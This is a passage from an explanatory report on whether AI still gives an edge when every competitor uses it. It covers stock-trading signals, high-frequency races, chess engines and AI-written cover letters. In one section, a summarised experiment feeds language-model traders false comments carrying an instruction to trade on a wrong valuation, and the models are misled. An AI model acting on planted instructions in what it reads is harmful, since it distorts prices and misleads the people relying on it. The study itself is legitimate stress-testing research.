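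The ratio fell throughout the sample. The last column below gives a rough standard error, about 1/√T for an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from T years of data.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The first and last periods are so short that the individual changes from one period to the next could be due to chance. The total fall, from 6.54 to 1.22, is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real change.

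Whether AI adoption caused that change is much less clear. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence only suggestive, because they could not observe who was trading with the help of a language model. Returns fell as adoption rose, but they acknowledge that changing market conditions could have contributed. Their sample of news released during the trading day was smaller, and the evidence of a decline was weaker there.

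The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall to adoption. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so much of the fall, from 6.54 to 3.68, came before most investors could have used either. Some professionals may have started earlier. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research by Sheng and colleagues, who found that hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) sharply increased their use of generative AI during 2022. Still, no fund had GPT-4 in 2021. The ratio of 6.54 is best understood as an estimate of what the model would have been worth to someone who had it more than a year before everyone else.

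Other results in the paper support the idea that the profit depended on being ahead of the market. The same strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66 with the older GPT-3.5 and a negative one with GPT-1 and GPT-2. In the paper's theoretical model, a language model must pass a quality threshold before it earns anything, and the threshold is higher in markets where more participants process news well. A model good enough to make money in 2021 could therefore fall below the threshold later, even if its quality stayed the same.

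Prices also drifted more after some kinds of news than others. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, they adjusted at once and left nothing to exploit. The drift was 0.26% after news of share dealing by company insiders and 0.34% after announcements about healthcare conferences. The drift was several times larger for small companies than for others.

How much of this profit anyone could have kept depends on trading costs. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, with daily trades equal to about 190% of its value. At a cost of 0.1% per round trip (a purchase and the later sale), it would have paid about 0.19% a day out of its 0.34% daily return. Over the whole sample, the simulated investment grew by around 700% before costs, by over 300% at a cost of 0.05% per round trip, and by over 100% at 0.1%, but it lost money at 0.2%.

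By the same arithmetic, the Sharpe ratio of 1.22 reached by early 2024 corresponds to a return of about 0.14% a day, if returns were as volatile as before. Only traders who paid less than about 0.07% per round trip would still have made a profit. Two funds with identical AI could therefore have made the same trade on the same headline, and one would have lost money because it paid more to trade.

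### Further signs of decay, and a theory of its speed

Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, found a similar decline for a different kind of AI, a time-series foundation model. These models learn from large collections of numerical sequences, such as sales or temperatures, and users can then adapt them to a task such as predicting prices. Zhang adapted one called TimesFM to stock prices at one-second intervals, retrained it weekly on the latest 12 months of data, and simulated trading with it. Its Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, as did an estimate of the best ratio anyone could have achieved with the model.

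This evidence comes from real prices, but the link to adoption is again an inference. The decline began before TimesFM became public and shows no visible break when either TimesFM or its successor was released. Other traders may have been improving their own methods throughout. The simulation also assumes that every order goes through at the next quoted price, which real traders can't count on.

Zhang's comparison between models is more informative about parity. Trading strategies that started from the same foundation model had similar combinations of risk and return, even when their settings differed, while strategies from conventional neural networks varied much more. One conventional network had an estimated Sharpe ratio of 3.44, higher than those of four of the five foundation models. The performance a firm gains by adopting the popular model may therefore not make up for its strategy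 becoming more like its rivals'.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, the model of investment firms that keep upgrading their AI, also includes a theory of how fast signals lose their value. It measures this by the half-life of alpha, the time in which a newly discovered signal loses half of its excess return:

h = ln 2/(θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which a signal would fade without AI (not the θ of Grossman and Stiglitz), and δ is the additional decay that AI traders cause. This additional decay grows with the share of institutions that use AI, the similarity of their signals, and how aggressively they trade. With θ at 0.012 a month, the half-life without AI is 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and the similarity of their signals is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model gives a half-life of 18 months. AI then accounts for more than two thirds of the total decay.

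The model includes a feedback effect missing from the simple example above. Traders retrain their AI systems on recent prices, which their own trades have already corrected, so the pattern looks weaker in the new data than it would have without those trades. At a half-life of 18 months, a retrained system would detect only about 31% of the signal's original strength. As one signal fades, money moves to the remaining ones and makes them fade faster. New mispricings also keep appearing, for example when tax rules make investors sell at the end of the year, and signals last longer when the mispricings they exploit are steadily replenished.

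The paper doesn't show that half-lives have actually fallen to 18 months. Its empirical section uses simulated funds, whose behaviour the researchers set to resemble real filings and returns. In the simulation, the typical quantitative fund's alpha falls from 3.6% to 1.0% a year, but the researchers chose that decline to match half-lives shortening to about 18 months, so it isn't independent evidence for the figure. The theory is useful because it identifies what the speed of decay depends on, above all how similar the rivals' signals are.

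### Races that competition does not end

High-speed trading is the strongest counterexample to the idea that competition removes trading profits. Economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their prices move together from minute to minute but not from one millisecond to the next. When one price jumps, a fast trader can buy or sell the other investment before its price catches up. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of the findings, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed the same.

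Faster rivals had no effect on the profit because exchanges handle orders one at a time during the day. When the futures price jumps, the first buyer to arrive gets the offers to sell the fund that are still open at its old price. A hundred equally clever rivals who arrive a moment later get nothing, but they don't reduce what the winner makes. In the overnight news example, by contrast, all the informed traders bought in one auction at one price, and their combined orders pushed that price towards the true value.

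These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data record only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages that trading firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which also include failed attempts to trade or to cancel an outdated offer. The dataset contains 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

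For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each company. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change), but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices, which amount to a tax of about 0.005% on trading.

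Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all race wins and losses. An earlier version of *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, put the top three firms' share at over half. Since these figures include losses, they mean that the same few firms mostly beat one another rather than a large field, and hardly anyone else is fast enough to take part.

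Economists call such earnings rents, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep a business going. The $5 billion is the total at stake before firms pay for the equipment that makes them fast, so we can't infer from it how much profit they keep. If the firms spend most of it on being a little faster than one another, they keep little of it as profit, as in the adoption dilemma of the previous section. This could change if an exchange collected orders for a fraction of a second and then executed them together at one price, because rivals with the same information would have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that market designs that eliminate these races would reduce the cost of trading against standing offers by 17%.

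More capable AI doesn't automatically help in such races, because larger models take longer to run. Zhang found that a model's predictions were most strongly linked to later prices at very short intervals, but considered trading in under 200 milliseconds out of reach for many users of large models. In a race that lasts a few millionths of a second, a simple program on specialised hardware beats any language model.

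### What newcomers still lack

Investment firms no longer differ much in their access to AI. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites a 2025 industry survey in which 91% of institutions said they used AI or planned to. If a lack of AI had been the main thing keeping small firms out of quantitative investing, many more of them should now be able to compete.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management takes roughly that view in its outlook for the last quarter of 2026, which says that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have lowered the barriers for new managers. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (30 November 2026) reports the opposite opinion from people who already run such funds. Amadeo Alentorn, head of systematic equities at Jupiter Asset Management, said that newcomers can set up simple models but that staying at the cutting edge still takes huge investment. His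 team manages $30 billion and has collected live data for 20 years. It uses records of its own trading costs to help predict the cost of the next trade, and he said no one can buy such data.

Alentorn has an obvious interest in telling clients that his firm is hard to copy, and the article contains no performance figures. But his point about trading costs fits the GPT-4 results, in which the same signal made money at a cost of 0.05% per round trip and lost money at 0.2%. When every firm can read the headlines equally well, one that trades more cheaply still has an edge, and that once-minor edge may decide who makes a profit. Investors also continue to put large amounts of capital into established teams. Xantium, which is due to separate from the investment firm Tudor in early 2027, expects to start with a record $9 billion.

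The practitioners also doubted that AI can find new sources of alpha. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that the data used to train AI systems contain few if any examples of good alpha research and a great many bad ones. He found the tools most useful for carrying out experienced researchers' ideas. He also warned that AI often produces strategies that do far better in historical simulations than in real trading. The article quotes Dan Morillo, former head of equity quant research at the hedge fund Citadel, who said in 2024 that "you don't make money off the consensus, you make money off the differences".

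There is evidence that even the consensus still has some value for investors. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) treats each of 12 OpenAI models released between 2021 and 2025 as a summary of the public text available up to its training cutoff, and extracts each model's outlook for about 7,000 US stocks. Stocks with a better outlook had higher returns over the following month, even after accounting for how the market already valued them. The link was stronger for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that the obstacle to prices reflecting this information is the difficulty of combining it from many documents, rather than a lack of attention.

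This counts against the view that widely available AI has already erased every profit from public text. But the main result pools all 12 models, so the average could hide a decline over time. The result also concerns a signal that predicts returns, not the returns that funds actually earn. Showing that funds gain from generative AI would require comparing the after-cost returns of funds that use it with those of similar funds that don't, and ruling out that better funds adopted it first.

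### When capable models trade alike

Rivals can end up making the same trades even if they use different AI models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models from several developers the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely the remaining behaviour of each pair of models matched.

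Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests traded more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. Average capability and shared developer together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. The 21 pairs share only seven models, so the relationship is less certain than these percentages suggest. Most of the models were small and cheap, and the strongest models might behave differently.

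The similarity matters because mistakes, like luck over many rounds, cancel out only when they are independent. If N traders make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as more traders join, but the second part does not. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and adding more models could not have reduced it below about 0.010.

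Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. In each run, some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one of three language models. When the models received sound information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the true value. When only language models traded, the average error was between $1.33 and $2.10. The least capable model produced the smallest error because it placed larger orders in response to each mispricing.

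The researchers then had all the models read eight false comments in every round, claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Prices now became less accurate as the share of language models grew. When only language models traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this part of the study, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

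The test was harsh. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the error may have come from following that instruction rather than from poor judgment. Each simulated market had only one asset and one type of language model, and no trader with independent information who could profit from the mistake. Real markets have many such traders, though a trader who bets against a crowd can run out of money before the price recovers.

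*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) proposes on conceptual grounds that prices increasingly reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information, and that cheaper analysis can create false signals as well as remove mispricings. If so, reading public news well would earn little once every rival's model interprets it the same way, but knowing when the models are all wrong could earn more than before, because their combined trades would push the price further from its true value. Each firm still has a reason to use the most capable model it can get, though, and in the experiment the most capable models agreed with one another most.

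## What happened to competitive chess when every player had a strong engine?

Researchers who study trading can rarely tell which firms use which AI. Chess is easier to study because the rules of each competition specify who may use an engine, a program that analyses positions and recommends moves. The best engines have been stronger than any human for about two decades, and Stockfish, the strongest, is free. In correspondence chess, every player may consult an engine on every move. In over-the-board chess, which is played face to face, players may use engines only to prepare. In engine tournaments, the programs play each other without human help.

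### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players once mailed their moves and now enter them on a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's page *World Championship 29 Final* lists a time limit of ten moves in 50 days, which is long enough to run an engine for days on a single move.

The table shows how often games in the world championship final ended in draws. The American league CCLA compiled the figures up to the 32nd final. Tani, the federation's title tournament commissioner, reported those for the last two finals in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025, 2026).

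| Final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–68 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |
| 34th | since December 2024 | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

The 15th World Correspondence Chess Championship final was the last in which most games had a winner. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the engines publicly available in 1996 were still too weak to influence play much. Draws had become somewhat more common before then, so engines don't explain the whole rise, but the steep part came after engines became strong.

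In the 32nd final, 17 players played one another once, and 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player, who seems to have abandoned most of his games, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves.

Four players tied for first place with two wins each, and each had beaten the player who lost 13 times. Edwards took the title on a tie-break that gives more credit for beating opponents who finished higher. His other win was against a player who finished half a point above the other players his three rivals beat, which put him ahead by 68.25 to 68. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) pointed out that this win came from a trivial blunder, apparently a slip in entering a move.

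The 33rd final was even closer. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins in November 2023, a year after the final began, and joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion and one of the finalists, died on 7 December. According to Tani, the final's only ten wins went to the players whose games against Dronov were unfinished when he died, and those ten shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

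### What the human still adds

Edwards rejects the idea that correspondence players merely copy their engines. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes several things he did himself. He chose openings that lead to locked pawn structures, where long plans matter more than calculation, and avoided forcing lines that let an opponent's engine find a clear route to a draw. He also ran two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second.

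He also had engines re-analyse moves they had rejected. Against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, he played a bishop move that engines rejected for days because it seemed to lose a knight a few moves later. When he had them analyse the position after that apparent loss, they found that a bishop sacrifice won by force. Lobanov had often played the opening, but his computer had never shown him this.

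That win, like the others Edwards gives as examples of human planning, came before the final. In the final, he tried to wear down Sergey Osipov over 119 moves. During one long manoeuvre, he ran his engines for at least five days on every move. They often rated more than a dozen moves as equally good, so he had to come up with the plan himself. Human effort may well have improved his position, but Osipov held the draw, and neither of Edwards's two wins in the final came from a plan of this kind. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he calls such slow manoeuvring perhaps the main hope human players have left.

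Some players think the human now does more harm than good. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one user reported that a 2024 candidates' event had produced 136 draws and a single win, which followed a blunder that wasn't among the engine's top five moves. Another replied that humans are still essential in the opening, where engines can't calculate far enough ahead.

They also disagree about whether an engine running on modest hardware would be enough to draw. Edwards calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with top correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges people who believe it to prove it. A Lichess user predicted that three minutes of Stockfish per move would draw every game, but knew of nobody willing to try. The answer matters beyond chess because, if three minutes is enough, a competitor with much less computing power than the leader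 can still avoid losing.

Edwards cites Russia's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad as evidence that hardware matters. He blames the result mainly on sanctions that kept Russian players from getting powerful computers. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title were Russian, and that final began after the sanctions did.

### Over the board

Over-the-board players can't use engines during a game, so an engine helps them only as far as they can remember its analysis and reach the positions they studied. Suppose a grandmaster finds a strong new 15th move at home. Her first opponent has to answer it with the clock running. The game is then published, and by the next morning every rival has used an engine to find the best reply, so the move may win her only one game.

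An episode from the 2018 world championship match shows how quickly this can happen. Magnus Carlsen nearly lost a game to Fabiano Caruana after pushing a pawn on move 14. During the game, DeepMind's engine AlphaZero suggested a different pawn move. Edwards tested the move and became convinced that it gave Black full equality. When an opponent in the 32nd correspondence final steered towards the same position, Edwards played AlphaZero's move and drew.

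New ideas don't always spread quickly. Edwards's winning bishop move against Lobanov was already in a free public archive when the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move. A player who studies harder can still gain an advantage, even when everyone has the same engine and databases.

The evidence on draws is less clear for top-level over-the-board chess than for correspondence chess. In the first world championship match, in 1886, 75% of the 20 games had a winner. In Carlsen's five title matches, under 25% of the slow games did, which The Spectator attributes to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Training also improved over the century between those matches, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of engines. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had already drawn 40 of the 48 games in their 1984–85 match, when engines were too weak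 to help either of them.

The draw rate hasn't kept rising since. Carlsen and Caruana drew all 12 of their slow games in 2018, but Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi drew only 8 of 14 in 2023. In the 2026 match in Geneva, the challenger Javokhir Sindarov led Gukesh Dommaraju by two wins to none after nine games.

The ninth game of that match shows why players without an engine at the board still make mistakes. Gukesh, who needed wins, chose the Modern Defence, an opening that gives White more space but leads to less familiar positions. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) called it the most error-ridden game of the match. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), both players were very short of time and Gukesh was close to losing when Sindarov blundered on move 32, and they drew. Both had presumably prepared with engines far stronger than themselves, but that helped little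 once they left the positions they knew.

Faster games produce more of these mistakes. Each match in the 2026 Grand Chess Tour finals consisted of two slow games, two rapid games and four blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes each. FIDE's *Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu wins Grand Chess Tour 2026* (2026) reported that Praggnanandhaa came from six points behind on the last day to beat Caruana 15–13, and that Wesley So took third place by winning all four of his blitz games. Organisers also like fast games because they suit spectators, so avoiding draws may not be the only reason for the format.

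Another response is Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting arrangements. Nobody can memorise openings for all of them, so players have to think for themselves from the first few moves.

The correspondence federation has also adopted the shuffled game, and its rules now provide for a World Correspondence Chess 960 Champion, according to ICCF. Shuffling should help less in correspondence play, because players can still ask an engine about every move. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), that seven-player event took almost four years and still needed an additional tie-break, based on which player had the lower rating. But one small event can't show how often such games end in draws. According to a user in *ELO rating*, Dronov had instead proposed giving correspondence players less time.

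### Engines against engines

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) decides each season's title in a 100-game match called the Superfinal. In Season 28, which ended in September 2025, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 57.5 to 42.5 and won its eleventh title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Stockfish won 36 games, drew 43 and lost 21. One of its wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, which *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes to a probable bug.

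These engines are much stronger than the best human players, yet they drew far less often than correspondence finalists do, because the organisers make them start from openings that favour one side instead of the normal starting position. The engines play each opening twice, once from each side. If the stronger engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5.

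The advantage should be neither too small nor too large. Engines measure it in pawns. According to a user in *ELO rating*, +1.00 gives the favoured side about a 50% chance of winning, and even +0.80 would lead almost entirely to draws. If the advantage is too large, the favoured side wins both games and the pair ends level. The African Chess Confederation calls such an opening "busted" in its report on Season 23.

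A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Engine A gains an average of 0.1 pawns on engine B during a game, and luck shifts the advantage up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns. A side wins if it ends more than one pawn ahead; otherwise the game is a draw. If each engine has the favoured side in half of 100 games, the expected results are as follows:

| Advantage from the opening | A wins | Draws | B wins | A's score |
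|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pawns | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 pawn | 32 | 50 | 18 | 57 |
| 2 pawns | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Engine A is equally superior in all three rows, but only the middle one reveals it.

Season 20 came close to testing this with real engines, because the organisers ordered the openings by increasing bias. Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games, according to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three. A 9–3 split could easily be luck in a single match, but Sadler notes that Stockfish had also pulled away late in Season 19.

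According to the results listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish and Leela drew 81 of 100 games in Season 14, which ended in early 2019, and Stockfish won by a single point. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish and a newer engine, Reckless, drew only 36. Engines improved throughout those years, so the decline in draws probably reflects a change in format, with more unbalanced openings, rather than worse play.

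Stockfish won that match 59–41, for its twelfth title in a row. Over the last four seasons it has won 14, 17, 15 and 18 more games than its opponent. This lead is fairly small, roughly the 50-point Elo edge in the earlier example of a 100-game match, but it has lasted. Both Stockfish and its rivals have kept improving. Chessdom considers each season's Stockfish clearly stronger than the last, and its article *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reported that Reckless had ended years of finals between Stockfish and Leela. Rivals can study Stockfish's public code, but by the time they catch up with one version, its developers have usually improved it.

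Stockfish doesn't win every kind of event. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* describes a tournament of short matches against many opponents, in which Leela won nine of its eleven matches and finished first by a point. Stockfish drew its match with Leela but dropped points against lower-rated engines. The engine that is hardest to beat in a long match isn't necessarily the best at beating weaker opponents, and luck also matters more in eleven short matches than in a hundred games against one rival.

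### A ceiling on useful skill

Draws become the usual result between equal players only when both are also close to the level of skill beyond which getting better no longer improves the result. From the normal starting position, that level seems to be the ability never to turn a drawn position into a lost one. Even a stronger player gains nothing against an opponent who has reached it. Equal players who still make mistakes, as amateurs do, tend to share the wins instead.

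Wilhelm Steinitz, the winner of the 1886 match, wrote that experts already agreed correct play by both sides should lead to a draw. The last two correspondence finals are strong evidence that those experts were right. The finals also suggest that the best human players, with engines and weeks to think, now play almost perfectly. Over the board, people still play well below that level, so skill, preparation and nerves continue to decide games.

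The limit on how much a stronger engine can gain depends on the format as well as the task. Stockfish's edge over Leela yields almost no extra wins from the normal starting position, but about 15 per hundred games from openings that the organisers chose because they favour one side. The choice of rules therefore strongly affects whether a small lead counts. That lead also matters far more to Stockfish's developers than to its users, who can all download the same engine.

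Many contests outside chess can't end in a draw. If two builders use the same AI to prepare equally good bids for a school, one of them still gets the contract, and the choice may depend on a past job or a personal contact, much as the 32nd correspondence title was decided by where a beaten opponent finished. Many contests also have no known limit on how well a competitor can do. A battery maker that can already cut its costs by 10% would still gain by cutting them by 20%. Where more skill always brings a better result, a small lead like Stockfish's can remain useful without anyone having to choose unbalanced openings.

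## Do job applicants still gain from AI when everyone applies with it?

Suppose 100 equally good applicants want the same job, and an AI writing tool doubles the appeal of any application. If each applicant's chance of getting the job is proportional to her application's appeal, that chance depends on how many of the others have the tool.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance of each user | Chance of each non-user |
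|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.98% | 0.99% |
| 50 | 1.33% | 0.67% |
| 99 | 1.01% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 1.00% | – |

The first user nearly doubles her chance of getting the job, but it falls back to 1% as the other applicants adopt the tool. A researcher comparing users with non-users would find that users are twice as likely to get the job, whether one of the 100 applicants had the tool or 99 did. That difference is almost entirely the user's gain when only one applicant has the tool, but almost entirely the non-user's loss when 99 do. Applicants therefore adopt the tool to avoid being left at a disadvantage, even when they gain nothing as a group.

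The table assumes that employers keep judging applications the same way. They have reason to change if they learn less from a letter that anyone can produce.

### Why a tailored letter can reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about ability they can't observe. An action signals ability if it is enough easier for able people that only they find it worthwhile. Most later research applied this to education. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) apply it to the letters that freelancers send with their bids.

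Suppose a letter tailored to the job is worth $20 to an applicant because it improves her prospects. A strong applicant understands the job quickly, so writing the letter takes her $10 worth of time. A weak applicant would need $30 worth of time, so he sends a standard letter. The employer can then infer that tailored letters come from strong applicants, even if nothing in the text proves it.

If AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for both applicants, both send one. The employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters, so it stops paying the $20 reward. The strong applicant saves $9 worth of time but loses her way of standing out.

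Good writing may also help simply because it makes an application easier for employers to understand. If so, a writing tool could improve hiring even if everyone used it.

### A trial in which few applicants had help

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the largest trial of writing help, which took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The trial included 480,948 people signing up to an online labour market. A random half got a program that underlined errors in their profiles, which served as résumés, and suggested corrections. The main analysis covers the 194,700 who completed a profile and received the platform's approval.

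Within a month, 3.3% of jobseekers with the program had found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). The two groups sent the same number of applications and asked for similar pay, so the difference probably came from how employers judged their profiles.

Employers' private ratings of the workers they hired averaged 8.84 out of 10 both with and without the program. Van Inwegen and colleagues take this as evidence that better writing mainly made applications clearer. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the program should have misled employers into hiring weaker workers, and their ratings should have been lower. However, the additional hires made up only about 7% of all hires in the group with the program, so they would have had to score at least two points lower than other hires to reliably produce a detectable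 difference in the average.

The program corrected what people had written but didn't write tailored letters for them, and employers had no reason yet to suspect AI. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected that more powerful tools would "ruin" writing as a signal. They acknowledged that they couldn't measure how many of the additional jobs came at other applicants' expense, but they expected this effect to be small because the newcomers in the trial were also competing with established workers.

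### What happens to the people without help

An ordinary trial can't measure such losses because its comparison group competes for the same jobs. In the table's 50-user row, users have a 0.67-percentage-point advantage over non-users. Half of that is users' gain over the 1% chance everyone had before, and the other half is non-users' loss.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, measured whether helping some jobseekers takes jobs from others. They studied a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers in France find work. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to give places to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose who got the places in each area. This let them compare people without help in an area where half had it with people in an area where nobody did. Any difference in employment between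 these groups measures displacement, the loss of jobs to people who had help.

After eight months, jobseekers with a place in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers without a place. The net benefit was very small. In a trial confined to one town, those losses would have made the programme look more successful than it was.

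Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, used a similar two-stage design to study a tool more like AI, an online dashboard that showed jobseekers vacancies and suggested occupations. Where fewer than half of jobseekers had it, users' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5%. Where more had it, they found that users substantially harmed one another's prospects by applying for similar vacancies. Good advice can therefore lose its value when too many people follow it, much as a trading signal does.

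Neither experiment involved AI-written applications. The best evidence on those comes from Freelancer.com, a site where employers advertise one-off tasks and workers reply with a price and a short letter.

### An AI letter writer for a whole platform

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to the job in one click. Workers needed a membership plan costing about $9 a month or more to use it. Employers couldn't see who used it.

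Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the tool's launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. Applicants used the tool for about 17% of the letters they sent after the launch.

One study estimated the gain to individual users by comparing changes among workers who had access to an AI writing tool with changes among those who didn't. Using the tool raised the tailoring of their letters by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had already written well-tailored letters improved least, so the tool narrowed the gap between good and poor writers.

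Access also raised the chance of a callback, in which the employer starts a private chat, by about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 7.4%, a relative gain of 5%. The evidence for this gain is weak because it depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, and even small departures from that assumption could explain the result.

The change across the whole market was much clearer. After the launch, the link between a letter's tailoring and its chance of a callback weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others, which suggests that people who still wrote their own letters also got less credit for them.

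That last figure is less certain than it looks, because Cui and colleagues could track only the use of the platform's own tool. Some of the apparently unassisted letters may have been written with ChatGPT, whose more capable GPT-4 model had come out five weeks before the tool launched. The study also had no second market without AI for comparison. But employers responded within the first month, and those who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

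A smaller trial casts further doubt on whether individual applicants gain. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a letter to one of four multinational companies in the spring of 2024. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know this, marked that group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants improved most, but the recruiters were no more willing to interview them.

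ChatGPT improved the generic parts of the letters, such as introductions and conclusions, but not the passages about motivation, which mattered more to recruiters. The trial had so few students that it could have missed a modest gain. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models and may have been worse at writing about personal motives.

In a second experiment with 401 recruiters, Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that recruiters guessed no better than chance whether an applicant had used AI. When they were told, they rated the best letters written without AI more highly. A strong writer would therefore benefit from proving that she wrote her own letter, but recruiters can't tell from the text.

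### Who gets hired when letters stop working

Galdin and Silbert also studied Freelancer.com, using 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade how well each cover letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $150. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85.

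The letters' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much from the differences. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application sent better letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores across all letters had also stopped predicting which workers would earn five stars.

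To estimate who would gain and lose if letters became useless, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the prices workers set and the time they spent on applications. They then simulated the same market without letters, so that employers could see only prices and public information such as reputation and country.

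Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect also depended on workers' costs:

| Ability | Cost of doing the job | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | Lowest fifth | −15% |
| Top fifth | Highest fifth | −24% |
| Bottom fifth | Lowest fifth | +14% |
| Bottom fifth | Highest fifth | +39% |

Without letters, workers compete more on price. More able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they find it harder to win on price. If they had lower costs, price competition would favour them and much of the damage would disappear.

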